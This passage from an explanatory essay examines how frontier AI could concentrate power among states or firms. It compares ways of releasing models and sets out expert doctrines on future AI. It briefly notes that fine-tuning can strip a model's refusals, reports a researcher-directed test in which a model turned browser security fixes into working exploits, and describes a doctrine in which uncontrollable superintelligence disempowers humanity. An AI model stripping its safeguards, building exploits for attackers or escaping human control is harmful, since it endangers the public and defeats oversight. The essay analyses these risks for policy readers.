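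A group like this might also be unusually hard to overthrow. A dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, any of whom can refuse an order. AI systems could do much of their work without refusing. Foreign pressure would be weaker too, because a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would have no rival strong enough to threaten it.

A company could try something similar, though it would need a monopoly on frontier AI and a large amount of productive capital, such as factories and robots. Forethought considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of this capital while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, which Forethought thinks is more likely soon after AI reaches human ability, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine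 months, and its competitors and government would have years to react. Forethought later found the faster growth more plausible than it had at first, because AI might improve rapidly before anyone used it to build factories.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify these dangers by whether humanity could recover. They call authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people catastrophic, because people might eventually overcome it. They classify a stable totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as existential, like extinction.

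By this test, a power imbalance between states becomes a long-term global danger when the weaker states can no longer undo it. Kestria's dropped tax is far from that point, because Kestria could still change suppliers. If those suppliers' home country had outgrown every other country, Kestria would have no comparable alternative. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey, who rated concentrated power about as likely as misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe, therefore had reason to treat it as more than a complaint about fairness.

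Other countries' independence could also protect people inside the leading country. A group that seized power in Washington or Beijing would be easier to resist if capable states elsewhere could shelter its opponents, refuse its demands and offer other AI systems. People who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship therefore have a reason to want Kestria to be less dependent, even if they care little about sovereignty for its own sake.

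### What is lost when a model becomes open

The most direct way to prevent such dominance is to let other countries have the technology. The United Nations panel compares four ways of releasing a model.

| Type of model | What others receive | Others' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing substantial | None | The greatest, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | The trained parameters | Medium | Almost none |
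| Open-source | The parameters and some of what produced them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | The whole process | The greatest | Almost none |

By these ratings, a developer gives up nearly all its ability to limit misuse when it releases the parameters. Publishing the training data as well gives others more control and reduces safety only a little further. The most important decision is therefore whether to release the parameters.

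For Kestria, the great advantage of an open-weight model is that its developer cannot revoke access, even under an order like the one against Fable 5. Kestrian engineers could also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) to understand local medical terms. But a criminal can use the same method to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

Mozilla sometimes publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before users receive the update. In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and for six releases the model turned them into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Researchers directed this work, so it is evidence of what the model can do, not of what criminals have done with it. But the developer of a closed model could cut off an attacker's access, while Z.ai cannot do so once the attacker has downloaded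 GLM-5.3.

The number of people with access to a very dangerous model matters even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 0.5% with five people and 63% with 1,000.

Agreements on restraint also become harder to keep as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 90% chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers, 35% with ten and 12% with 20. In practice their choices would affect one another, so one defection could end the agreement, but good inspections could reassure everybody at once.

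These invented figures suggest that how far AI spreads matters a great deal. Going from one frontier developer to five, in different countries, would make a monopoly much harder to establish and add few potential misusers. If AI then spread to anyone with enough computers, there would be thousands more potential misusers, and the balance of power might not improve much further.

Dangerous abilities can spread while economic and military power becomes more concentrated, partly because criminals and states need different things from AI. A criminal needs a model that is good enough for a particular crime, and one that is six months old may be. The same model may still leave a state such as Kestria behind, because Kestria's bargaining power depends on how its AI compares with the best. Downloading the model also doesn't give Kestria any chips, so the United States could run many more copies of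 it.

Open models are still useful to a dependent state. Kestria's hospitals need a model that works every day more than they need the world's best one, and its security staff can use an open model to search local software for flaws. The danger comes mainly from releasing models with abilities the world cannot yet defend against, which is a reason to decide on each release case by case, with independent testers.

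### Three forecasts behind the disagreement

People who agree on the size of today's gap can still disagree about whether concentration or spread is more dangerous, because they expect different things from future AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The last column of the table adds what each doctrine seems to imply about letting frontier AI spread.

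| Doctrine | What AI becomes | Can people control it? | Main danger | Implication for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few years | Yes, whoever builds it can | A rival gets it first and overpowers everyone | Bad if it helps a rival catch up |
| Extinction | Superintelligence, about as soon | No | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power | Bad, because more developers might build it |
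| Replacement | A powerful tool that takes over many jobs without overturning the military or economic order | Broadly yes | Concentrated wealth and power; mass manipulation | Often good, because it increases competition |

Followers of the dominance doctrine think a lead in automated AI research would keep growing until the leader could easily disable its rivals' defences, so a four-month lead might be decisive. Under the extinction doctrine, the same lead hardly matters, because the winner would also lose control of its AI. Followers of the replacement doctrine may see it as an ordinary, temporary commercial advantage.

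Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people expect AI to become powerful enough to overturn the existing order, and whether they think anyone could control it if it did. Their views on sovereignty often matter less. An official in Delhi and one in Washington who both expected uncontrollable superintelligence in 2027 would probably agree on more than would two Indian officials who disagreed about that prediction.

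Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurry and that many experts hedge between them. The scheme also has no obvious place for an outcome that Forethought takes seriously, in which AI transforms the economy and stays under control, but copying prevents any country from dominating. That outcome would be the most favourable for spreading AI's benefits. One of the paper's contributors is the ControlAI campaigner Andrea Miotti, so readers should not take it as a neutral account.

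### Observations that would favour each side

Some evidence that would help settle the dispute could arrive within a year or two.

| What to watch | More reason to fear concentration | More reason to fear spread |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight and Chinese models | It grows well beyond a year, especially in AI research | It stays at a few months as models become more dangerous |
| Speed-up from AI research | Only the leaders speed up | Followers soon speed up too |
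| Effect of blocking distillation | The leaders' advantage roughly doubles | The followers barely slow down |
| Security of the best models | Developers keep models and methods secret | Thieves obtain them, or staff leak them |
| Use of power | A leading government cuts off allies, or a small group escapes the control of courts and voters | Criminals cause serious harm with altered open models |

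Each of these would be stronger evidence if people agreed beforehand on how to interpret it. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without one, they can treat a six-month lead as too small this year and a 12-month lead as too small next year.

The speed of research inside the leading companies may be the most informative thing to measure, but it is also among the hardest for outsiders to observe. Comparing released models would reveal a sudden acceleration only after it had begun, perhaps too late for Kestria or anyone else to respond. Regular independent estimates like METR's, covering Chinese as well as American developers, would give other governments earlier warning that a lead was becoming permanent.
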